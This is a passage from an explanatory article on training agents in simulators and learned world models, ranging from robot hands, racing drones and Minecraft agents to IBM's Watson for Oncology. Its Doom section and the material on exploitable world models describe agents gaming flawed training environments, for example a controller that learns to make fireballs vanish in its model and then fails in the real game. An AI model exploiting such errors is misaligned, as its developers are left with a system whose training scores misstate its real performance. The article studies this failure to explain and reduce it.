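where μ measures how well the fingertips grip and mg, the weight, is 0.88 newtons. If μ is always 0.8 in the simulator, the policy learns to press with 0.55 newtons, the lightest grip that works. A real cube with μ = 0.6 needs 0.74 newtons, so the robot drops it. If μ instead varies between 0.5 and 1.1 during training, and drops cost enough, the policy learns to press with 0.88 newtons. That holds the real cube, even though nobody measured its friction. But if dust on the fingertips lowers μ to 0.4, the grip needs 1.10 newtons and the cube falls again.

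This safety requires the policy to grip harder than is usually necessary. A policy with memory can do better because it can detect the cube slipping and tighten its grip.

Randomisation also covers only what the designers thought to vary. If the simulator doesn't model the stretch in a robot's cables, varying the friction may not produce a similar effect.

### The Rubik's cube hand

The best-known test of domain randomisation is OpenAI's robot hand, which Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The policy had to learn to turn the top face and to flip the cube to bring another face to the top, using one hand and without dropping it.

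The team first corrected a mistake that randomisation might not have covered. In their earlier simulator, the two end joints of a finger moved by about the same amount, but in the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. They added simulated tendons and pulleys to reproduce this and adjusted the model to match recordings of the real hand. These changes improved performance significantly.

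They then let the training program choose how much to randomise:

1. Training began in a single simulated world, with settings based on measurements of the real robot.
2. In some episodes, the program set one parameter to the edge of its current range and drew the others at random.
3. If the policy did well enough at that edge, the program widened the range. If it did badly, the program narrowed it.

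By the end, the cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (Earth's is about 9.8). Gravity doesn't vary like this in a laboratory, but Akkaya and colleagues thought a policy trained in so many different simulated worlds would have to learn to adjust to whichever one it was in. Tests in simulation support this. The first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and when the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered.

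They measured the benefit on an easier task, in which the hand turns a plain block to as many as 50 requested positions in a row. The simulated scores are averages over 500 trials and the real scores over 10.

| How the ranges were set | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

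The simulated score was almost useless for choosing between the first two policies. The hand-set ranges had worked well in an earlier project, but nobody had retuned them after the hardware changed. The gap between simulation and reality was even larger for the team's vision network. Without randomised images, its error in judging the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, compared with 6.5 and 7.8 degrees when randomised images were used.

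Training for the Rubik's cube used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The test was a hard scramble that needed 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. To save labour, the researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as difficult as solving it. The best policy completed the whole sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the sequence and got halfway in 2 of 10 trials.

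Few scrambles need that many turns, so the hand would have done better on a typical one. It also kept working, at least for a while, when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which had been in its training. They did not measure these successes, though, and the policy was far from reliable, since it usually dropped the cube on a hard scramble.

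### The Swift racing drone

Engineers can also measure where the simulator is wrong and correct it. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues did this in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) for Swift, a drone that raced three human champions. Each race was three 75-metre laps of a course with seven gates. Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer, and the human pilots had a week to practise on the course.

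Swift's policy first trained in simulation for 50 minutes on one workstation. It then flew the real course for about 50 seconds, while outside cameras recorded exactly where the drone was. Comparing this record with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own sensor estimates revealed two kinds of error.

One was in the physics. The team added a correction to the simulated acceleration:

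a = a(simulator) + a(residual)

The residual is the average error at the five recorded moments most similar to the current one in the drone's motion and thrust. The other error was in perception, because motion blur at high speed made the drone's estimate of its own position drift. The drift differed from flight to flight, so the team fitted a statistical model to generate many plausible patterns of drift, then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator.

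| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. It had the advantage of reacting in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and it could sense its own acceleration. But its camera captured only 30 images a second, compared with 120 for theirs.

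Four of Swift's ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because it was slower. Swift had practised flying the course alone, and its policy received no information about the other drone. It flew as fast as it could even with a comfortable lead, when a human pilot might slow down to avoid a crash. It had not learned to recover after a crash, and a change in lighting could make its vision fail. The corrections made the simulator accurate for one drone on one course, but they could not add situations missing from Swift's practice.

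Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift's method with domain randomisation in simulated tests with realistic air resistance or sensor errors. Swift's method succeeded in every test, while the randomised policy could not finish a lap in any of them. They acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, since only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave the other methods the same data on sensor errors, those methods completed more of the course, but only Swift's finished it reliably. This is good evidence that a little real data can help more than a lot of random variation, at least for a robot flying near its physical limits.

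In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi using only one camera. A neural network trained in simulation controlled its motors directly, whereas Swift had used a conventional controller to run the motors. In the same year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia corrected a simulator for a humanoid robot by recording how the real robot moved and training a network to compensate for the difference between the real and simulated movements. After more practice in the corrected simulator, the robot copied athletic human movements more accurately.

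### Teaching physics to language models

Physics simulators can also help train language models, which have no body. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) describes Sim2Reason, a system that uses the MuJoCo simulator to generate physics questions. Sim2Reason assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and slopes, computes how they move, and turns the results into written questions, such as what the velocity of block A is after three seconds. The language model receives a reward if its answer is within 5 per cent of the simulator's.

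The language models only read descriptions and write answers. They never act in the simulator or watch anything move, and they had already learned physics from text. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* (Lindahl, 2026), nevertheless describes the training as placing the models inside virtual worlds.

The simulator's answers could still mislead a model. If a block slides off its slope or hits a pulley, the motion no longer matches the problem in the text, so the program cuts the recording when it detects a sudden jump in acceleration. A model can also get the right number by bad reasoning, for example by treating a block and the movable wedge beneath it as a single object. To catch this, the program removes a part of the scene or glues parts together, runs the simulation again, and discards the question if the answer stays the same. This filter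 removed about 15 per cent of questions. The smallest model scored 13.2 per cent on real Olympiad problems with the filter and 7.1 per cent without it.

The main test was 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, with written captions in place of diagrams. None of the additional training used problems written by people.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% |
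| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% |

The gains are between 4.3 and 7.5 percentage points, a little below the "5-10" in the paper's abstract. On 77 problems, 5 points is about four more correct answers, but all five models improved, so the gains are unlikely to be luck. The 32B model gained much more on mechanics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, rising from 34.4 to 52.3 per cent.

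It is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning physics. The 32B model also improved at competition mathematics, from 78.4 to 82.8 per cent on one benchmark. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the smallest model on 17,000 mathematics problems instead, its Olympiad score rose to 10.0 per cent, a gain more than half as large as the one from simulated physics. They report that Sim2Reason beat two 32B models trained on mathematics, which scored 24.7 and 25.5 per cent, but the comparison uses their Qwen3 model, which scored 35.6 per cent before any training on simulated questions. Their Qwen2.5-32B model, a fairer match, scored 25.2 per cent, about the same as the other two.

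Part of the benefit probably came from practising long calculations with answers a program could check. Simulated physics had an advantage for the smallest model, and it can supply new questions where people have written few. Lindahl suggests the method could help robots understand the physical world, but the researchers tested it only on written problems.

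## Agents trained inside simulators learned from data

A world model is a simulator that learns from recordings, whereas engineers wrote MuJoCo and other physics simulators by hand. An agent can practise on the model's predictions. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) credits an early version to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a control system an extra network to predict the system's future inputs.

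World models let agents practise where nobody has written down the rules, or where real practice would be slow or dangerous. But they also give the starting data much more influence. In Go, a program can correct what it learned from weak human games by playing under the actual rules. A world model's predictions about anything its recordings leave out are guesses. Real games corrected MuZero's model, but an agent that practises only inside a world model has no such correction and learns from the guesses too.

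### A Doom level learned from random play

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play one level of the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the level.

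1. A player that moved at random played 10,000 games, and the researchers recorded every frame and action.
2. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, the core of the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. It based this on the current numbers, the action and a memory of earlier frames. Its output was a set of possible next frames with probabilities, because the same situation can develop in different ways.
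4. A very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, practised inside the second network, which generated one compressed frame after another. An evolutionary algorithm varied the controllers and favoured those that survived longest.
5. The researchers put the finished controller into the real game.

The best controller averaged about 1,100 steps over 100 real games, compared with 820 for the top entry on a public leaderboard. The world model had learned how the agent moves, that walls stop it, and how several fireballs fly at once. It couldn't keep track of the number of monsters, but the controller didn't need an accurate count to dodge the fireballs.

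Random play was good enough here probably because the monsters shoot at any player, skilled or not. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that in a more complicated world, an agent reaches most places only after it has learned to get around, so recordings of random play would show little beyond the starting area. They suggest training the agent in the model, sending it out to collect new recordings, using them to improve the model, and repeating the cycle.

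### The agent that put out fireballs

In early experiments, the controller found a way to survive in the model without dodging fireballs, which doesn't work in the real game. In at least some rollouts, it moved so that the monsters never fired. If a fireball started to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear.

The world model only predicted likely next frames and had no rule that fireballs keep flying. Its predictions were unreliable after sequences of movements that were rare in the recordings, and training favoured any controller that happened to make such movements and lived longer as a result. The controller also received the world model's memory as an input, which made the errors easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

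They reduced the problem by adjusting the "temperature" τ, which sets how much randomness goes into the choice among the predicted frames. In simplified form, the model chooses an outcome to which it gives probability pᵢ with the adjusted probability

P(i) = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Suppose the model gives a 10 per cent chance that a monster shoots. At τ = 1, it shoots 10 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.1, the chance falls below one in a billion, and at τ = 1.15 it rises to 13 per cent. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

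| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The controller trained at a temperature of 0.10 nearly always survived the full minute in the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play. At this temperature the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it could survive there without learning to dodge.

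Added randomness helped in two ways. It brought back events that the model gave some probability but did not rate most likely, such as a fireball being fired. It also made tricks unreliable, because a precise series of moves that puts out a fireball is useful only if the model responds the same way each time. Noise in hand-written robot simulators works similarly. With the randomness set to 1.15, the fireballs flew more erratically than real ones and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason, so the real game was easier than practice. At 1.30, practice was so hard that the agent learned less, though its results varied less from game to game.

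The model's scores ranked the five controllers in almost the reverse of their order in the real game. Someone with access only to the model would have chosen a temperature of 0.10. Choosing the temperature therefore required the real game, even though the controller never trained in it.

### How small errors add up

Each prediction in a rollout becomes the input for the next one, so errors accumulate. Suppose a model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, and one wrong step makes every later step wrong. The chance that a rollout is still right after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, which is 90 per cent after 10 steps, 37 per cent after 100 and less than 1 per cent after 500.

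The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, turns this into a limit on the error in a model's estimate of a policy's value. The value J(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the model's next-step probabilities, over all situations and actions. If δ is 0.01, the model's next step can match the real one at least 99 times in 100.

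While the model and reality agree, the rewards are the same. After they part, the rewards differ by at most 1 per step. So

|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ Σₜ γᵗ [1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

where h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It is also the highest possible value, since a policy that earns 1 at every step has value h. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this version of the lemma, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024 and which nobody can tighten without further assumptions.

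With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, the model's estimate is off by at most 0.83 out of 10. With a horizon of 100, it can be off by almost 50 out of 100, an error sixty times as large.

These are worst cases, because many errors, such as a wall of the wrong colour, don't matter, and some later errors cancel earlier ones. But model exploitation makes harmful errors more common than they would be by chance. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that the generated experience follows the current policy, so errors compound along the paths the policy takes.

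### Stopping the rollout early

One remedy for compounding errors is to start each rollout from a recorded situation, stop after a few steps, and use a value estimate in place of the remaining steps. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step is still right 95 per cent of the time after five steps. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, mention a well-known example from 2019, model-based policy optimisation, which takes short rollouts from a group of models instead of one.

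With short rollouts, the agent relies more on its value estimates, which can also be wrong. If a plan earns a reward only after 200 steps, no five-step rollout contains both the start of the plan and the reward. The value estimates have to carry information about the reward back from one rollout to another, as TD-Gammon's did from each position to the one before.

Recent results suggest the trade is often worthwhile. *WISE* (2026), a method for training robot policies, uses the world model only at selected moments and limits how far ahead it predicts. It produced better policies than using the model throughout, with about 80 per cent fewer calls to the model. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) randomly varies how far ahead the model predicts, so that an agent can't learn to exploit a fixed stopping point. Its agents practised seven video games only inside a world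 model, learned from recordings of a mixture of expert, middling and random play. They did better than earlier methods on levels absent from the recordings.

### When a model prefers the worse policy

A model can misjudge every policy and still be useful if it ranks them correctly, much as TD-Gammon chose good moves with inaccurate value estimates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by the order in which a model ranks policies. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

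J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

For example, a machine might have two buttons and earn a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks, then nothing. In reality, the left button is always safe, and each press of the right button has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine. The model swaps these risks, so its prediction of the next step is off by only one percentage point for either button.

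With a horizon of 100, always pressing left is worth 100 in the real environment and always pressing right is worth 50.3. The model swaps these values, so an agent trained in it learns to press right and gets about half the return the model predicts. The paper uses a similar two-state example to prove that its error bound is the best possible.

The paper's main theorem is that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly, and cases where every policy has the same value, either in the model or in reality. The theorem applies to any set of policies that includes a region where action probabilities can vary freely, even if every policy in the set is close to the best.

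The argument is easiest to picture with a map on which every point is a policy. One landscape over the map shows each policy's real value as height, and another shows its value in the model. If the uphill directions differ anywhere, some small step from that point goes up in one landscape and down in the other, and the policies at its two ends are an exploiting pair. If the uphill directions agree everywhere, both landscapes rank all policies the same way. Most of the proof concerns this last claim. It uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to the whole map.

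This result is less alarming than it sounds. It shows that a badly ranked pair exists, but not that training will find it, and the two policies might differ in value by a millionth. So the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε, in which the model and reality must each prefer their own choice by more than ε. This cannot happen as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

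With a model error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps would require δ = 0.0001. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). Under this rule, looking ten times further ahead requires a model with one hundredth of the error.

However, δ is the largest error over all situations and actions, including those missing from the recordings. Nobody can measure this for a model that generates video, and it may well be close to 1 somewhere. If so, the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, hardly more than a single step. The formula helps explain why long plans go wrong in a learned model, but it is less useful for certifying that a particular model is safe.

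### Errors in the learned reward

In many systems, a network also has to learn the reward from data. Timor and colleagues separate the damage that this causes from the damage that wrong predictions of the next situation cause. For environments without randomness, they prove that

|J_real(π) − J_model(π)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C · ε_dyn

C = γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next situation. L_r, L_f and L_π measure how sharply the reward, the next situation and the policy's action can change when the current situation changes slightly. A reward error counts once at each step, while an error about the next situation also affects later steps. C grows with each of the three L's, so smoother models and policies are safer. The formula holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, meaning that small differences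 shrink from each step to the next after discounting.

The limit held in all 525 test cases, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. It is therefore more useful for identifying which errors matter than for predicting how large the gap will be.

In one artificial control task, Timor and colleagues also found that ten times as much data reduced the reward error by 89 per cent but the error in predicting the next situation by only 22 per cent. They expect the exact ratio to vary between tasks. Some difference makes sense, because a reward is one number and describing a situation takes many.

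Running more rollouts averages out random reward errors, which are too high as often as too low, but it doesn't remove systematic ones. If a network consistently rewards a robot for a cup that is about to fall over, the average of a million rollouts contains the same mistake.

### Identical recordings, different agents

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested whether two agents with the same recordings end up about equally good. They used 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple games. Their agent was Dreamer 3, one of a series of agents that learn almost entirely inside world models. Dreamer 3 normally acts in the environment, trains its world model on the recordings, practises inside the model, and then repeats the cycle.

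They compared three versions:

- The active agent went through this cycle and collected its own data.
- The passive agent collected nothing. It learned from all of the active agent's recordings, which it had from the start.
- The tandem agent also collected nothing. It received exactly the same batches of data as the active agent, in the same order, and differed only in its random starting weights.

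The active agent usually did best, and the tandem agent often did much worse. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its final route appeared in the recordings a median of 650 times, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's.

The recordings suited the active agent because they contained data that corrected its own mistakes. If its world model wrongly predicts a shortcut through a wall, the agent tries the shortcut, hits the wall, and adds the collision to its data. The tandem agent starts with different weights, so its model may predict a shortcut through another wall, which the active agent never had a reason to test. The tandem agent then practises using this shortcut and discovers the wall only in the final test. It is then somewhere unfamiliar, where its model predicts badly, and its next action often makes things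 worse.

An agent that overestimates how well an action will turn out normally corrects the error by taking the action and seeing the result, but an agent that learns only from recordings can't do this. Ordinary supervised learning has less of this problem. For example, two image classifiers with different starting weights usually end up about equally accurate, because neither chooses the pictures it is tested on.

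A wrong world model was only part of the reason the tandem agent did worse than the active agent. It still did worse when Chen and colleagues gave it a copy of the active agent's world model at every step of training. The difference was small in a task with a hopping robot and large in one with a four-legged robot. In some tasks, though, passive agents learned faster than the active agent because they had examples of success from the beginning.

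### Why a simulator needs to see failures

Companies that collect data for robots mostly record experts. Those recordings suit a robot that will copy what it sees, but a simulator must also predict what happens when an action is wrong. If every recorded hand grips the cup properly, a model has little evidence that a clumsy grip will drop it. To test the effect of learning only from skilled behavior, Chen and colleagues trained passive agents on just the second half of the active agent's recordings, made after it had become good at the task. These agents did worse than agents trained on all the recordings, and their world models made larger errors in the situations the agents encountered.

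Another set of recordings came from an agent rewarded for exploring. It trained several models to predict the same thing and got more reward where they disagreed, which led it to situations it could not yet predict. Passive agents that learned from these recordings generally beat the explorer, and in some tasks they matched an active agent that had trained for the task. They did much worse in two harder tasks because too few recordings were relevant to the goal. In the harder of the two, rewarding both exploration and the task worked better than rewarding exploration alone.

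The passive agent also generally caught up with the active agent when 10 per cent of its data came from its own actions. A more selective version collected its own data only when its model's error on new test runs was more than 1.35 times the error on the recordings. It needed to collect an average of 5.67 per cent of its data this way across the 31 tasks. This figure excludes the test runs, which also took place in the original environment, so the total amount of new experience was higher.

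### Dreamer 4: diamonds from recordings alone

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without practising in the game. A player has to gather wood for a pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, find and smelt iron for a third, and then dig for diamonds. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

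Earlier agents had found diamonds by playing the game. Dreamer 3 did so after 1,400 hours of play, without human data but with a simplified way of making tools. Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings, which OpenAI had paid people to produce. The 2,541 hours of recordings contain video, every mouse and keyboard action, and a log of events such as a player making a tool.

Training had three phases:

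1. The world model learned to predict the next frame from the previous frames and actions.
2. The same network learned to predict which actions people took for each of 20 tasks, and when a task earned a reward. This gave it a policy that imitated people.
3. The policy practised inside the world model, starting each rollout from a recorded situation. The world model stayed fixed, and nothing from the real game entered training.

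In the third phase, training reduced the following loss:

L = (1 − α) · mean of log π(a) over bad actions − α · mean of log π(a) over good actions + β · mean of D(π‖π₀)

An action counts as good if the rollout went at least as well as the value estimate predicted, and as bad otherwise. The first two terms make bad actions less likely and good ones more likely, with equal weight on each group because α is 0.5. The loss doesn't depend on how good or bad the result was, so an absurdly high prediction has no more influence than a slightly high one. The last term is the same kind of penalty as in Diplomacy. Its anchor, π₀, is a frozen copy of the policy that imitated people, and β is 0.3. The penalty keeps the agent closer to behaviour that the recordings cover, where the world model is more likely to be right.

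Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds:

| Item obtained | Imitation, from scratch | Imitation, starting from the Gemma 3 language model | Imitation, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4, after practice in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
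| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only seven games out of 1,000. Its success at obtaining an iron pickaxe is better evidence that practice in the model worked. With no new data, practice raised the success rate from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent and cut the time needed from 17 minutes to 13.3. But a larger gain, from 0.6 to 16.9 per cent, came before any practice, because learning to predict video had taught the network things that were also useful for imitation. The agent also had help with planning from a fixed list that told it which task to do next, from chopping wood to mining diamonds.

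The researchers tested the world model by having a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built, so an agent practising there could have learned that placing a few blocks is enough to build a wall.

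Dreamer 4's model still has serious errors. It uses only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items can become unclear or change into something else. Hafner and colleagues describe it as far from a full copy of the game.

They also trained the policy to imitate stretches of play in which someone completed a task, but trained the world model on an even sample of all the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations". This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a model needs to see failures as well as successes.

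Dreamer 4 is therefore compatible with the results on passive agents. It had a much larger model, broad recordings that included long stretches of free play, and a penalty for leaving recorded behaviour. The passive agents, which used the standard Dreamer 3, had no such penalty. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most. Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can improve on the people it imitates, or at least on its own imitation of them, without any new experience.

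Models may also be able to learn from video without recorded actions, which is far more common. When the researchers supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model got 85 per cent of the benefit of the full action data on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another.

Collecting diamonds is no longer a good measure of how well AI can play Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that agents based on Google's Gemini 4 model had beaten the whole game by October 2026. Dreamer 4's result matters more for robotics, where a half-trained agent can break things while it practises.

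### Robots that practise in generated video

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first learn by imitating demonstrations. In 2026 several groups further trained such policies by reinforcement learning inside a world model that generates video of what the robot's camera would record.

The problem from Doom also occurs here. *WoVR* (2026) shows a world model generating a successful grasp from commands that make the real robot miss. As the policy trains, its actions become less like those in the recordings, so the model makes more mistakes. WoVR addresses this partly by updating the model to match the changing policy. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also improves the model and the policy together, and its model can generate realistic failures when it receives bad commands. *HaWMPO* (2026) leaves the errors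 in place but tries to make them less rewarding. A separate network scores how hallucinated each generated clip seems, and the training program adjusts the reward accordingly.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tested on real robots whether expert demonstrations are enough to train a world model. It compared a model trained on expert data with WorldSync, a new model designed to follow the robot's commands more closely. Both started with the same policy and had the same amount of robot time and training. The policy improved on all four tasks with WorldSync, but with the expert-trained model it failed to improve or became worse at packing boxes and collecting pens. Final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with WorldSync. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so 12 points is a difference of three successes, but the advantage appeared in every task.

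*GroundedDream* (2026) also found that the quality of the model matters. Its world model learned from 80 recorded attempts on a real two-armed robot. Practice in this model raised the average success rate on four tasks by 8 points over imitation, and by 20 points after the researchers aligned the model's predictions more closely with real physics. The largest gain comes from *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), in which training with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent.

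World models can also supplement real practice. *World-Gymnast* (2026) updated its model with new data from the robot, and its policy then closed a drawer in 95 per cent of attempts. *WorldSample* (2026) mixed real and generated experience throughout training. It averaged 82 per cent success on five real tasks, compared with 56 per cent for HIL-SERL, an established method for training on real robots. On an insertion task it reached 95 per cent success with half as many real steps.

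## Watson for Oncology: cancer advice learned from invented patients

Watson for Oncology was a commercial IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It learned by supervised training on largely invented patients, with a doctor's preferred treatment as the correct answer. This was not self-play, because the program never practised with copies of itself. But like agents that train only inside world models, it learned from invented cases instead of real outcomes, so nothing in training could show that a treatment had failed.

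Google's medical chatbot AMIE also trained partly on invented patients, in its case through self-play, and it has done much better in tests.

### How doctors trained Watson

In 2012 IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading New York hospital, to train Watson on cancer. IBM began selling the product in Asia a few years later. Most of what is known about the training comes from two investigations by STAT, a medical news site. The first, from September 2017, also appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The second, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), relies on slides that Andrew Norden, then a senior IBM health executive, presented inside the company in mid-2017.

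Doctors and IBM engineers wrote descriptions of hypothetical patients. The doctors then marked each possible treatment as recommended (green), worth considering (orange) or not recommended (red), and Watson learned to do the same for new patients. It also searched the medical literature for studies to display beside its advice, but the advice came from what the doctors had taught it, and the studies did not always match. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had.

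STAT's reporters watched three oncologists and five engineers prepare Watson to advise on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what to recommend when six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. One doctor pointed out that there was little evidence, but they had to give the program an answer, so they chose one. Later sessions would add cases of real patients from the hospital. Even then, Watson would learn which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred rather than which patients had lived longer.

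By July 2017 the number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. According to Norden's slides, nobody had used statistics to decide how many were needed, and one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. Even 635 cases give poor coverage, because ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether the cancer has spread or the kidneys work normally, allow 1,024 combinations.

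Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and said it was based on vast experience. That defence is reasonable where less experienced doctors would otherwise have to guess. But specialists often disagree, especially after a first treatment has failed, and many customers did not know whose opinion they were getting. A doctor at a Florida hospital, for example, told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation".

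The hospital also defended the invented cases. It said Watson had first trained on historical patients, but IBM found that invented patients designed to represent the hospital's real ones worked better. Old records can't show how to use a new drug, and standards of care change quickly. So invented cases can be useful, but that doesn't show that these were representative or that the treatments attached to them were the best ones.

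### The patient with severe bleeding

Norden's slides included the case of a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab, a drug that stops tumours from growing new blood vessels. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label carried the strongest type of US warning against giving it to patients who were bleeding seriously.

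STAT did not report why Watson made this mistake. One plausible explanation is that bevacizumab was a common choice for similar lung cancers, and few or none of the training cases had severe bleeding. Because the patients were invented, the program also couldn't learn from any harm the drug would cause. Real records might not have prevented the mistake either, because doctors avoid giving the drug to such patients, so the records would contain few examples of the harm. A hand-written rule based on the warning would have been a simpler safeguard.

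The hospital said it believed this recommendation was part of system testing and that no real patient had received it. The documents described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", but STAT found no mention in them of harm to patients. IBM replied that it had used feedback and new evidence to improve the product, with 11 software releases in the previous year. It said 230 hospitals were using Watson for Oncology by then.

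IBM later withdrew the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### Did local doctors agree with Watson?

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured how often its advice matched that of local doctors, usually a tumour board (a group of specialists who discuss each patient). The Indian and South Korean figures below come mainly from Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gives the Thai results and the Indian rate for breast cancer, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports the Shanghai study. The Danish study was unpublished, and STAT gave no sample size.

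| Country | Cancer | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Lung | 112 | 96% |
| India | Breast | 638 | 93% |
| India | Rectal | 124 | 93% |
| India | Colon | 126 | 81% |
| China (Shanghai) | Colorectal | 250 | 91% |
| Thailand | Nine types | 590 | 80–81% |
| South Korea | Stomach | 185 | 49% |
| Denmark | Not stated | Not stated | About 33% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as agreement. Most studies counted a match if the doctors' choice was either green or orange. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. The seven with full data covered 1,738 patients. The doctors' choice was green for 55 per cent of these patients, orange for 29 per cent, and red, meaning Watson advised against it, for 10 per cent. For the other 6 per cent, it was not among Watson's options.

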